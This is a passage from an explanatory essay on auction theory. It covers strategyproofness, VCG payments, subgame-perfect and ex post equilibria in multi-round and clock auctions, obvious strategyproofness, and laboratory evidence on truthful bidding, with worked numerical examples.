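# Strategyproofness and subgame-perfect equilibrium in auctions, and why the equilibria of multi-round auctions are hard to find

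## Auctions as games: values, rounds and equilibrium

An auction is a procedure for deciding who gets something, and at what price, when the seller does not know what it is worth to the people who want it. Bidders submit offers, and rules announced in advance determine the allocation and payments from those offers. Governments sell radio spectrum this way. Firms and public bodies also use reverse auctions, in which suppliers bid, to find the supplier who can deliver most cheaply.

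Auction theory treats an auction as a game, a situation in which one participant's best move may depend on what the others do. The field goes back to a 1961 article by the economist William Vickrey. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, call it the first serious attempt by an economist to analyze market rules in detail and design better ones. Computer scientists later took up the same questions in algorithmic game theory, and also asked how much bidders must communicate and how long it takes to compute what they will do. Both groups want to know how much a designer has to assume about bidders before she can predict that an auction will end well. She needs to assume very little for some auctions, but for others she must assume that bidders look many moves ahead and predict one another correctly.

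### Values, allocations and payoffs

When a seller offers several different items, a bidder's *valuation* is a function that gives the most she would pay for each possible bundle of them. By convention, the empty bundle is worth zero, and an extra item never makes a bundle worth less, because she can throw it away. A valuation for two items therefore consists of three numbers, and one for twenty items consists of more than a million, which is one reason auctions of many items are awkward to run.

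Values are *private* when each bidder's value depends only on her own tastes or circumstances. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where learning how much someone else would enjoy the dinner gives a bidder no reason to change her own value. The value of an oil field is not private, because a rival's estimate of the reserves is information about what the field is worth to everyone. The classic results on truthful bidding require private values, and Ausubel and Milgrom note that the results fail as soon as this assumption is dropped.

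An *allocation* assigns each item to at most one bidder. Its *welfare* is the sum of the bidders' values for what they get, minus any costs, and an *efficient* allocation is one with the highest possible welfare. A bidder's *payoff* is her value minus her payment. If she values a painting at 10 and pays 8, her payoff is 2 and the seller receives 8, so their total is 10 whatever the price. Payments therefore don't affect an allocation's welfare, and an efficient auction may raise a lot of money or none.

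Measuring payoffs this way leaves out bidders with a hard budget, such as a firm that would profit from a licence at a price of 8 but can raise only 5. Ausubel and Milgrom had no data on how often real bidders face such limits, but suspected that many do.

In a procurement auction, the bidders are sellers. Each has a cost instead of a value, and a winning seller's payoff is the payment minus the cost.

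### The second-price auction and VCG

In a first-price auction, the most familiar sealed-bid format, the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. A bidder gains nothing by bidding her full value, even if she wins, so she has to bid less to profit. How much less depends on what she expects the others to bid.

In Vickrey's second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so bidding her true value is best for her whatever the others do.

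The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends this to any number of items. Each bidder reports a whole valuation. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the greatest total reported value, call it $\omega^*$, and charges each bidder the loss that her presence causes the others:

$$p_i = \max_{\omega} \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(\omega) - \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(\omega^*)$$

Here $b_j(\omega)$ is the value that bidder $j$ reports for allocation $\omega$. The first term is the total value the other bidders could have had if bidder $i$ were absent, and the second is the total value they get when she takes part. With only one item, the others get nothing when she wins and would have had the second-highest value without her, so the formula gives the second price.

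Brown University's lecture handout *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) gives an example with two items and three bidders. Bidder 1 values either item at 2, bidder 2 values either at 1, and neither gains anything from having a second item. Bidder 3 values either item alone at 1 but the pair at 4. The efficient allocation gives both items to bidder 3, for a welfare of 4. Without her, the other two would get at most 2 + 1 = 3 in total, by taking one item each. With her, they get nothing, so she pays 3 − 0 = 3 and her payoff is 4 − 3 = 1. Bidders 1 and 2 pay nothing, because removing either of them would not change what the remaining bidders get.

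Bidder 3's payoff of 1 equals the amount her presence adds to total welfare, which rises from 3 to 4. In general, a truthful bidder's payoff in VCG equals the amount she adds to total welfare.

Prices of this kind can look odd. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two identical items and two bidders. The first bids 12 for one item and 13 for the pair, and the second bids 12 and 20. Each wins one item, but the first pays 20 − 12 = 8 and the second pays 13 − 12 = 1, even though both bid 12 for a single item. The prices differ because each bidder pays the extra amount that the other bid for a second item.

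### How items combine

What an auction can achieve depends heavily on how a bidder's values for separate items combine. The table gives one example of each pattern that matters in the theory, using two items, A and B.

| Valuation | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Unit-demand | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Submodular, and gross substitutes | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Complements | 10 | 10 | 40 |

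With an *additive* valuation, a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, while with a *unit-demand* valuation it is worth only as much as its most valuable item. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) gives the example of someone who would pay 10 for a blue shirt or a red one, but only 10 for both.

A valuation is *submodular* if an item never adds more value to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. In the table, B adds 6 for a bidder with nothing and 3 for a bidder who already has A. Economists call this property decreasing marginal value.

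A bidder satisfies the *gross substitutes* condition if raising the price of some items never lowers her demand for the items whose prices did not rise. In the third row of the table, if both items are priced at 2, the bidder buys both for a payoff of 9 − 4 = 5, since a single item would give her only 4. If the price of A then rises to 4, she drops A but still buys B, because B alone gives her 6 − 2 = 4 and the pair gives her only 9 − 6 = 3.

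Submodularity and gross substitutes are equivalent for two items but not for three. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of a bidder who values items 1, 2 and 3 at 2, 2 and 4, and any bundle of two or more at 4. Her valuation is submodular but violates gross substitutes. At prices of 0, 1 and 2, she buys items 1 and 2, for a payoff of 3. If the price of item 1 rises to 2, she stops buying item 2 even though its price hasn't changed, because every bundle that contains it now gives her a payoff of at most 1. She buys item 3 alone instead, for a payoff of 2.

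*Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (2014) sets out the standard hierarchy, in which every additive valuation satisfies gross substitutes and every gross-substitutes valuation is submodular. Unit-demand valuations also satisfy gross substitutes. The submodular class is much larger than the gross-substitutes class. Lehmann and colleagues proved that, with three or more items, submodular valuations have positive measure among all valuations, while gross-substitutes valuations have measure zero. A valuation drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost surely not satisfy gross substitutes.

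Theorists spend so much time on this small class mostly because it guarantees market-clearing prices. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford proved in 1982 that if every bidder's valuation satisfies gross substitutes, there are item prices and an allocation in which each bidder gets a bundle she likes best at those prices. Any such allocation is efficient. Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti later showed that the condition is close to necessary, since for any bidder who violates it, one can find gross-substitutes rivals such that no such prices exist. An auction that searches for market-clearing prices by adjusting them step by step may then fail because there are none.

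The usual cause is *complements*, items worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The last row of the table shows an example from Lehmann and colleagues, in which a dinner guest would pay 10 for a fine steak, 10 for a bottle of Château Lafite, and 40 for the two. At 15 each, she buys both and gains 10. If the price of the wine rises to 35, she buys neither, even though the steak still costs 15.

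### One round or many, and who knows what

In a *sealed-bid* auction each bidder submits once, without seeing the other bids, and the auctioneer computes the result. The second-price auction and VCG both work this way.

In an *iterative* auction, bidders respond to prices or to one another's bids over several rounds before the outcome is final. The best-known example is the open auction at Sotheby's or Christie's, where people keep topping the last offer until nobody will go higher. Parkes and Kalagnanam, writing about procurement, see an advantage in letting bidders revise their offers. Suppliers who will meet the same competitors again want to reveal as little as possible about their costs, and an iterative auction can let them reveal this information only as needed.

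A *sequential* auction is a series of separate sales to the same group of bidders. The auctioneer sells the first item, announces the winner and the price, and goes on to the next. Each sale is final, whereas a bidder in an iterative auction may lose in the fifth round everything she was winning in the fourth. *Multi-round auction* refers to both types.

Auctions are also classified by what the bidders know. Under *complete information*, the bidders know each other's values or costs. The auctioneer need not know them, and if she did, she could allocate the items without an auction. Under *private information*, each bidder knows her own values and has at most a probability distribution for everyone else's. This is different from having private values, as in the celebrity dinner, which means that my value does not depend on yours, even if you know exactly what mine is.

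Complete information is a strong assumption, most plausible where a few firms have bid against each other for years. Theorists often start from it anyway, because it can be hard to work out how a multi-round auction will go even when every bidder knows the others' values.

### Trees, plans and equilibria

The standard tool for games with several moves is the *game tree*. Each point where a player must act is a node, each available action is a branch from that node, and each path ends in a list of payoffs.

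In a small example, Ann values an item at 12 and Ben values it at 9, and both know this. Preparing a bid costs the bidder 2 each time, win or lose. Ann moves first and either bids 3 or stays out. If she stays out, Ben takes the item at the reserve price of 3 without preparing a bid. If she bids, Ben can raise to 6 or drop out. If he raises, Ann can raise to 9 or drop out, and the auction then ends.

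| What happens | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays out | 0 | 6 |
| Ann bids 3, Ben drops out | 7 | 0 |
| Ann bids 3, Ben raises to 6, Ann drops out | −2 | 1 |
| Ann bids 3, Ben raises to 6, Ann raises to 9 | −1 | −2 |

*Backward induction* solves the tree from its end. At the last node, Ann has already spent 2 on her first bid. Raising leaves her at −1 and dropping out leaves her at −2, so she raises. Ben can foresee this, so he knows that raising to 6 would leave him at −2. Dropping out gives him 0, so he drops out. Ann can foresee that too, so she compares 7 from bidding with 0 from staying out. She bids 3 and wins.

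A *strategy* is a complete plan, with an action for every node at which the player might have to move. Ann's strategy here is "bid 3, and if Ben raises, raise to 9". The second half is never carried out, but the strategy must include it because it is why Ben drops out.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. The solution above is a Nash equilibrium, but not the only one. Suppose Ben plans to raise to 6 whenever Ann bids, and Ann plans to stay out (and to raise to 9 if she ever reached the last node). Given Ben's plan, Ann would end at −1 or −2 by bidding, so staying out is best for her. Ben gets 6, the most he can get anywhere in the tree. Neither gains by switching, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a threat that Ben would not want to carry out, since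 raising would cost him 2 once Ann had bid. It is also wasteful, because Ben ends up with an item that Ann values more. Welfare is 9, compared with 12 − 2 = 10 in the backward-induction outcome.

*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats. A *subgame* is the part of a game from some node onward, treated as a game itself. Ann and Ben's tree contains three subgames: the whole game, the part that begins with Ben's move, and Ann's final choice. A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Ben's threat fails this test in the subgame that begins with his move, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one found by backward induction.

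Bidders in real auctions usually bid simultaneously, as they do in each round of a sequential auction. Backward induction still works, but each node is now a small simultaneous game. One finds a Nash equilibrium of the last round for every possible history, replaces that round with the equilibrium payoffs, and moves back one step. If a round has several Nash equilibria, the choice among them can change bidders' incentives in all the earlier rounds, so a single auction may have many subgame-perfect equilibria, some much better than others.

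*Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2011) gives an example that needs only the first two rows of the valuation table. An additive bidder values each of two items at 5. A unit-demand rival values either at 4 and has no use for a second. The auctioneer sells A and then B. If the additive bidder wins A, the rival bids the price of B up to 4, so she gains 1 in the second round. If the rival wins A, he doesn't bid on B, and she gets it for nothing, a gain of 5. Winning A is therefore worth 5 + 1 = 6 to her before she pays for it, and losing it is worth 5, so she will pay at most 1 for an item she values at 5. The rival expects to gain nothing in the second round if he loses the first, so he is willing to pay up to 4 for A and gets it for about 1. Total welfare is 4 + 5 = 9, while the efficient allocation would give her both items, for a total of 10.

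The loss arises even though no bidder makes a mistake, because selling the items in rounds gives the stronger bidder a reason to let her rival win the first one.

An auction with two items and two bidders can be worked through in a paragraph, but one with a much larger game tree can't. If two bidders can each choose among 100 possible bids, every round has 10,000 possible outcomes, and ten rounds have 10^40. A strategy must specify a bid for every history that could precede each round. For some auctions, theorists have found a pattern that describes the equilibrium, so no one has to work through the tree, but for others they have not.

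Private information complicates this further. If Ann does not know Ben's value, she does not know which of many possible trees she is in, and "the game from here onward" is not well defined unless we also say what she believes about him. Theorists then use versions of equilibrium that specify beliefs as well as strategies.

### Two promises

An auction is *strategyproof* if each bidder has a strategy, determined only by her own values, that is best for her whatever the others do. In a sealed-bid auction, that strategy is normally to report her values truthfully. Strategyproofness concerns only incentives, so it does not guarantee efficiency. For example, giving the item away by a lottery that ignores all the bids is also strategyproof. VCG is both strategyproof and efficient.

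The designer can instead promise that her auction is *efficient in subgame-perfect equilibrium*. A bidder's best bid may then depend on what the others will do, now and in later rounds. The designer promises that if all the bidders correctly foresee one another's play from every point to the end of the auction, and each does the best she can given that play, the items will go where their total value is greatest.

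## What strategyproofness guarantees, and how revealing bids can destroy it

Strategyproofness gives each bidder a plan she can follow without predicting what the others will do. In a sealed-bid auction, the others can only submit a list of bids, so her plan has to do best against every such list. In an auction with rounds, the others can see her bid and respond to it, so her plan has to do best against every possible way of responding. Some auctions are strategyproof with sealed bids but not with rounds, even though the bids determine the winner and the price in exactly the same way.

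### Best against every plan

The computer scientists Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, define a dominant strategy for auctions in which bidders send messages over several rounds and everyone sees every message. Let $s_i$ be bidder $i$'s strategy and $s_{-i}$ the strategies of all the others. Together these determine the bundle $f_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ that she receives and the payment $p_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ that she makes. Her strategy is *dominant* if

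$$v_i(f_i(s_i, s_{-i})) - p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i(f_i(s_i', s_{-i})) - p_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

for every other strategy $s_i'$ she could use and for every $s_{-i}$. An auction is strategyproof if every bidder has such a strategy for each valuation she might hold.

The definition is demanding because its condition must hold for every $s_{-i}$. The others' strategies are plans too, and a plan may be "bid high if she bids 10, and low otherwise". When bidder $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, the definition holds the others' plans fixed, but the bids those plans produce may change.

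A sealed-bid auction avoids this complication because nobody sees a rival's bid before submitting her own. One can then prove by cases that bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction. Let $v$ be the bidder's value and $h$ the highest bid among her rivals. If she wins, she pays $h$, so she earns $v - h$ whatever her own bid was.

If $h$ is below $v$, she wins by bidding truthfully and makes a profit. Any other bid above $h$ would earn her the same profit, and with any bid below $h$ she would lose and earn nothing. If $h$ is above $v$, she loses by bidding truthfully and earns nothing. Any other bid below $h$ would have the same result, and with a bid above $h$ she would win but pay more than $v$. If $h$ equals $v$, she earns nothing whether she wins or not. So no bid earns her more than the truthful one.

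In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Shengwu Li (2024) describes a bidder who values the item at \$40 but is tempted to bid \$50 to improve her chances. The higher bid changes the result only if the best rival bid is between \$40 and \$50, and in that case she wins but pays more than the item is worth to her.

A similar argument covers VCG. Substituting the VCG payment into a bidder's payoff gives

$$v_i(\omega^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(\omega^*) - \max_{\omega} \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(\omega).$$

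Her report has no effect on the last term and affects the first two only through the chosen allocation $\omega^*$. If she reports truthfully, the auctioneer maximises the sum of those first two terms, so he chooses the allocation that is best for her.

A bidder in either auction therefore doesn't need to know how many rivals she has, what they value, whether they are rational, or whether they have found out her own value. Vickrey thought that this would bring a "considerable saving in mental strain". Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, points out that bidders also have no reason to spy on competitors.

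She still needs to know her own value and trust the auctioneer. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a dishonest auctioneer could open her bid of 10 and invent a rival bid of 9.99. Auctioneers can also be wrong about their own rules. When Google began selling advertising by auction, it claimed its format was strategyproof. The claim was false, though Li believes it was an honest mistake.

### The serial second-price auction

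Now suppose two bidders bid one after the other, and the second sees the first bid before making his own. The higher bid still wins, and the winner still pays the other bid. Dobzinski and colleagues use this "serial" version to show that a small change is enough to lose strategyproofness. Bidder 1 values the item at 10. Bidder 2 plans to bid 9 if she bids exactly 10, and 0 if she bids anything else.

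| Bidder 1 bids | Bidder 2 replies | Price | Bidder 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Lying earns her ten times as much. Any given pair of bids still produces the same winner and price as it would with sealed bids. But the proof by cases held $h$ constant while comparing her possible bids, and here $h$ is 9 in one row and 0 in the other. She no longer has a dominant strategy, because her best bid depends on how bidder 2 plans to react.

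Bidder 2's plan may seem bizarre, since he has no obvious reason to single out a bid of 10. Dominance requires truthful bidding to be best even against bizarre plans, but the guarantee also fails against sensible ones. *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings* (Schummer and Velez, 2019) describes a last bidder who bids truthfully unless an earlier bid already exceeds his value, in which case he bids zero. He loses nothing by doing so, since he could win only at a loss.

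Suppose the later bidder values the item at 12 and the first bidder again values it at 10. If she bids 10, he bids 12 and wins. If she bids 13, he gives up, and she gets the item for free and earns 10. Under complete information, these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because his reply is a best response to every bid she could make and her bid of 13 is best given his replies. The item goes to the bidder who values it less, and the seller gets no money. In another subgame-perfect equilibrium, he always bids 12, she bids 10, and the result is efficient. If she can rely on him to bid his value whatever he has seen, bidding her own value is again best for her. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness and is called an ex post equilibrium.

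### When a loser's bid matters to someone else

Schummer and Velez attribute the problem to a property they call *bossiness*. A rule is bossy if a participant can change someone else's payoff, but not her own, by changing her report. The second-price auction is bossy because a losing bidder can set the winner's price anywhere below the winning bid without changing her own payoff. The first bidder can then profit from any bid, truthful or not, that leads a later bidder to give up.

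Schummer and Velez show that non-bossy rules are safe to run in sequence under complete information, but not always when preferences are private.

In their counterexample, four people share 4 units of a divisible good. Each has an ideal amount, and her payoff falls by 1 for each unit her share is above or below it. The *uniform rule* gives everyone the same share, except that some people get their ideal amounts. If the ideals add up to more than 4, these are the people who want less than the common share. If the ideals add up to less than 4, they are the people who want more. The rule is strategyproof when reports are sealed, and it isn't bossy.

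Suppose the four announce their ideals aloud, in order, and the true ideals are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The preferences are correlated. Everyone knows that either persons 1, 3 and 4 all want 2 units, or persons 3 and 4 want nothing and person 1 wants 2.5 or 3. In the equilibrium that Schummer and Velez construct, person 1 never announces 3. If person 2 heard a 3, she would conclude that person 1 really wants 2 and that persons 3 and 4 would therefore ask for 2 each. She would expect to get 1 unit if she asked for 1 or more, so she might as well ask for 2.

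Her inference is wrong. Persons 3 and 4 ask for nothing, so persons 1 and 2 end up with 2 units each. Person 1, who wants 3, foresees this, so she announces 2.5 and gets 2.5. She is strictly better off lying, even though the rule is strategyproof, because a truthful report would have misled someone else about what was still to come.

A condition on beliefs rules this out. If the order of reports is known, and nobody's private information ever excludes a preference that another person might otherwise have, then every sequential equilibrium of a strategyproof, non-bossy rule gives everyone the payoff they would get if all were truthful. A sequential equilibrium specifies both strategies and beliefs, and each action must be best given those beliefs. Independent preferences satisfy the condition. It fails in the example because knowing that person 1 wants 3 means that person 3 cannot want 2.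 The theorem is of limited help for auctions because the second-price rule is bossy.

### Clocks, where the rounds do no harm

Some auctions with many rounds still give each bidder a dominant strategy. In an *ascending clock auction* for one item, the auctioneer raises the price steadily, and each bidder either stays in or leaves for good. When only one bidder remains, she wins at the current price. A bidder's dominant strategy is to stay until the price reaches her value and then leave.

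To see why, suppose that her value is \$40 and the price stands at \$30. If she leaves now, she gets nothing. If she stays until \$40, she either wins for less than \$40 or gets nothing, so staying can't make her worse off. Once the price is above \$40, she can win only at a loss, so she should leave. Neither step depends on what the other bidders do. They may watch her and respond however they like, but they can only change the price at which she wins or stop her from winning.

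The trick from the serial auction fails here because a bidder can't announce an exaggerated bid in advance. If her value is 10, she behaves the same way until the price reaches 10 whether she is truthful or pretends her value is 11. By the time a rival could see the difference and reward her by dropping out, she would be paying more than the item is worth to her.

A bidder in a clock auction also needs less trust in the auctioneer. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) notes that her best strategy is still to stay in while the price is below her value, however the auctioneer chooses the prices. This holds even if he gives each bidder a separate clock and runs the clocks at different speeds.

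With several items, though, public clocks can destroy strategyproofness again. Suppose an additive bidder values each of two items, A and B, at 5, and the auctioneer runs a separate public clock for each. Her rival plans to drop out of B at once if she immediately drops out of A, and otherwise to stay in both until the prices reach 5. She earns nothing if she bids truthfully on both, but about 5 if she gives up A at the start, because she then gets B almost free. Two simultaneous sealed-bid second-price auctions would have been strategyproof for her, but with public clocks, her bidding on one item can affect the price of the other.

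Clock auctions also work for buying, provided each seller has only one item to sell. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned \$19.8 billion of radio spectrum rights, and as part of that process ran a reverse auction to buy out television stations. It made each station an opening offer. A station could refuse and stay on the air, or accept, in which case the FCC either bought its licence at that price or made a lower offer. A station did best by accepting until the offer fell below what staying on the air was worth to it.

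The FCC's side was far more complicated. The stations that remained on air needed channels on which they wouldn't interfere with one another, and checking whether a set of stations would fit meant solving a colouring problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million interference constraints. Few bidders could have checked those calculations, but Li observes that they didn't have to, because the argument for bidding truthfully doesn't depend on how the FCC computed its offers. The argument does depend on a station being able only to accept an offer or leave. It would fail if a seller could also freeze her price and stay in.

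Milgrom and Segal (2017) analysed this family of auctions in *Deferred-Acceptance Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*. In simulations based on the FCC's auction, the clock format led to nearly efficient outcomes and cost the buyer less than a Vickrey auction.

They also showed that such auctions resist collusion in the sense that no group of bidders can make every member strictly better off by departing from truthful bidding. The first member to depart cannot strictly gain. If she leaves early, she gets zero, and truthful bidding would have given her at least that. If she stays too long, she can only trade at a loss.

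VCG does not prevent bidders from gaining by misreporting together. Suppose one bidder wants only item A and another wants only item B, and each values their item at 2. A third bidder values the pair at 5 and either item alone at 0. With truthful reports, the third bidder wins both items. If the first two each claim a value of 5, they win, and the VCG formula charges each of them 5 − 5 = 0. Each gains 2, but the total value of the allocation falls from 5 to 4.

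### What a clock can lose

Clock auctions sacrifice some welfare to get these properties, at least when some bidders need many units at once. *The Performance of Deferred-Acceptance Auctions*, by Dütting, Gkatzelis and Roughgarden, studies the standard test case, the *knapsack auction*. The seller has a fixed number of identical units, and each bidder needs a particular number of them and gets no value from fewer. The units are therefore complements for any bidder who needs more than one.

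A small example with 4 units shows where the loss comes from. One large bidder needs all 4 and values them at 13 in total. Four small bidders need one unit each and value it at 12, 6, 4 and 3, for a total of 25, so serving them is better. The auctioneer doesn't know this. She runs a price clock for each side and always raises the price on the side whose standing offers add up to less.

When the small bidders' price reaches 3, all four are still in and their offers total 12. The next rise drives one out. Three remain at a price of 4, two at 6 and one at 12, so their offers never total more than 12. The large bidder outlasts them and wins, so welfare is 13 instead of 25. With more units and more small bidders with values of 12/5, 12/6 and so on, the small bidders' combined value would grow without limit, but their offers would still never total more than 12.

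By the end of the clock auction, the auctioneer knows how much the departed bidders valued winning, and she would like to call some of them back. But doing so would destroy strategyproofness, because truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in this auction only if a bidder who leaves is certain to get zero. VCG would find the efficient allocation in this example, but Dütting and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can run VCG for knapsack auctions in general unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

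### Obvious strategyproofness

The ascending clock auction and the sealed-bid second-price auction are nearly equivalent in theory. Choosing when to leave the clock amounts to choosing a bid, and the bidder who would stay longest wins at the price where the last rival left. Yet people in laboratory experiments bid truthfully far more often with the clock. Li proposed an explanation in 2017, based on how much a bidder has to think through to see that truthful bidding is best.

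In the sealed-bid auction, a bidder has to compare bids case by case. If her value is \$10, bidding \$11 might win the item at a low price, and bidding \$10 might win nothing. To see that \$11 is no better, she must notice that whenever \$11 wins at a low price, \$10 would have won at the same price. In the clock auction she can skip that step, because while the price is below her value, the worst outcome of following the truthful strategy is at least as good as the best outcome of leaving.

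Li turned this into a definition. Take a strategy $s_i$ and any alternative $s_i'$, and find a point $I$ where the two first prescribe different actions. Write $u_i$ for the bidder's payoff. The strategy $s_i$ is *obviously dominant* if, at every such point,

$$\sup_{s_{-i}} u_i(s_i', s_{-i} \mid I) \;\le\; \inf_{s_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s_{-i} \mid I).$$

The left side is the best possible result of deviating, and the right side is the worst possible result of not deviating. Both are taken over everything that might have happened before $I$ without her knowledge and everything the other bidders might do afterwards. An auction is *obviously strategyproof* if every bidder always has an obviously dominant strategy. Every obviously strategyproof auction is strategyproof, but the sealed-bid second-price auction is strategyproof without being obviously strategyproof.

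Li also proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person with a particular cognitive limitation can recognise it as dominant. This person knows which results could follow from each of her actions but can't compare them, case by case, with the results of acting differently.

The requirement severely limits welfare when there are several items. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron and Schoepflin, 2025) reports that with $m$ items and $n$ bidders, no deterministic auction of this kind can guarantee more than a fraction $1/\min\{m, n\}$ of the best possible welfare, which is a tenth with ten items and ten bidders. A designer can reach this bound by selling all the items as one lot with an ascending clock. The bound holds even for additive and unit-demand bidders, for whom VCG is efficient and easy to compute.

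The auctioneer cannot set sensible prices for whoever speaks first, because it has not yet learned anything about the other bidders. Ron and Schoepflin get around this by having the auctioneer question a random sample of the bidders and use the answers to set prices for the rest. This guarantees, on average, a quarter of the best possible welfare for additive bidders and about 37% for unit-demand bidders. They also prove that no such randomised auction can guarantee more than 87.5%, assuming that the auctioneer never pays bidders and no bidder ends up with a loss.

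### Clock against sealed bid in the laboratory

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin ran the original comparison in 1987. They told each subject what a virtual prize was worth to her and paid the winner that value minus the price, so they could see whether people bid truthfully. In the clock auctions, 76% of prices were at the second-highest value, as theory predicts. In the sealed-bid auctions at most 20% were, and thirty rounds of practice did not fix this. However, they tested each format on only two groups of bidders.

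Li repeated the comparison with 18 groups of four in each format. Values ranged from \$10 to \$130. Each group played ten rounds, then ten more of a variant designed to be unfamiliar to everyone. In the variant, the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random surcharge of up to \$3, and paid that surcharge on top of the second-highest bid. The table gives the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid truthfully.

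| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | \$8.04 | \$3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | \$4.99 | \$1.77 |
| With surcharge | 1–5 | \$3.99 | \$1.83 |
| With surcharge | 6–10 | \$3.69 | \$1.29 |

These errors are large, given that a winner could expect to earn only about \$4 if everyone bid truthfully. All four differences between the formats are statistically significant.

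Li found the same pattern outside auctions. Four subjects chose among four cash prizes in order of priority, either by submitting ranked lists in advance or by picking in turn from what was left. Ranking the prizes by cash value is a dominant strategy and should be easy, but 36% of the games with lists ended differently from how they would have under dominant play, compared with 7% of the games with picking in turn. When Li ran a single round with stakes twelve times as high, the figures were 40% and 8%.

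People also make such mistakes outside the laboratory. Li cites studies of admissions to Hungarian universities and to Israeli graduate psychology programmes. Both admissions systems used strategyproof rules, yet some applicants ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one.

The results leave little doubt that clocks help people bid truthfully. Whether obvious strategyproofness is the reason is less clear, because Li's two auction formats differ in several ways. In the clock auction, a bidder sees the price rise step by step, makes her decisions as it rises, and can see how many rivals are left. Of these features, only making decisions as the price rises makes the auction obviously strategyproof.

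Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated the three in a 2022 experiment, which Zhang (2026) reviews at length in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*. In one treatment, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play out the result. This removed about half of the gap between the sealed-bid auction and the full clock auction, although Li's theory predicts no effect because the rules of the sealed-bid auction were unchanged. Letting people decide as the price rose removed a further 12% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40%, although that information is irrelevant to a bidder who knows her own value.

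Zhang's explanation is that a clock draws attention to comparisons between neighbouring bids. Suppose a bidder values the item at \$3.50 and bids are in whole dollars. To compare a bid of \$4 with one of \$7, she has to think about several possible rival bids. To compare \$4 with \$5, she has to think about only one, because the results differ only if the best rival bid is exactly \$4. (Zhang assumes that the item goes unsold in a tie.) A clock presents these easy comparisons one at a time, even to a bidder who only watches it. But watching a passive clock also gives bidders more vivid feedback on the bid they have just made, which could explain the effect instead, and Zhang concedes that the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

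Zhang also doubts that obvious strategyproofness captures difficulty in general. If White has a winning strategy in chess, that strategy is obviously dominant, since its worst result is a win and no alternative can do better, but it isn't obvious in the ordinary sense. Li's definition covers the effort of thinking through what others might do, while chess is hard because the right move is hard to find.

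### A dominant strategy that nobody has to play

Even when every bidder understands the auction perfectly, a strategyproof auction can have a Nash equilibrium that gives the item to a bidder who values it less than another does. Suppose Ann values the item at 10 and Ben values it at 6 in a sealed-bid second-price auction. Ann bids 0 and Ben bids 12. Ben wins, pays nothing and earns 6, and no other bid would earn him more. Ann could win only by bidding above 12, and would then pay 12 for an item she values at 10. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although Ann values the item more.

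Bidding truthfully is still a dominant strategy for both of them, but only a *weakly* dominant one, meaning that it never does worse than another bid and sometimes does no better. Against Ben's bid of 12, Ann earns nothing whether she bids 0 or 10, so she has no reason to prefer the truthful bid.

The equilibrium is fragile. If Ann sees any chance that Ben will bid below 10, bidding 10 is strictly better for her than bidding 0. Ben is also taking a risk, because he would lose money if Ann bid between 6 and 12. A designer may reasonably expect bidders to avoid this equilibrium, but strategyproofness alone doesn't rule it out. If Ann and Ben bid against each other repeatedly and have settled into it, neither has a reason to change their bid alone.

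Tatsuyoshi Saijo, Tomas Sjöström and Takehiko Yamato responded in 2007 with a stronger requirement called *secure implementation*. Telling the truth must be a dominant strategy, and every Nash equilibrium must produce the outcome that the designer wanted. To meet this requirement, a rule must satisfy *rectangularity*. If each participant would do exactly as well by switching to the truth while the others' reports stayed the same, rectangularity requires the outcome to be the same as if everyone had told the truth.

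The second-price auction violates rectangularity. When Ben bids 12, Ann does equally well by bidding 0 or 10. When Ann bids 0, Ben does equally well by bidding 12 or 6. Rectangularity would therefore require the outcome to be the same when Ann bids 0 and Ben bids 12 as when Ann bids 10 and Ben bids 6, but Ben wins in the first case and Ann wins in the second.

Very few rules pass this test. Schummer and Velez note that the uniform rule also fails, and that among strategyproof rules without bossiness, typically only certain dictatorial ones succeed. Other theorists have kept the familiar rules and tried to exclude the bad equilibria, for example by counting only equilibria that survive joint deviations by groups, or only those that real people might plausibly play.

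## Ex post equilibrium in ascending auctions

When an auction runs in rounds, designers usually can't protect a bidder against every plan her rivals could adopt. They instead offer a guarantee that holds whatever the rivals' values are, as long as the rivals follow the strategies prescribed for those values.

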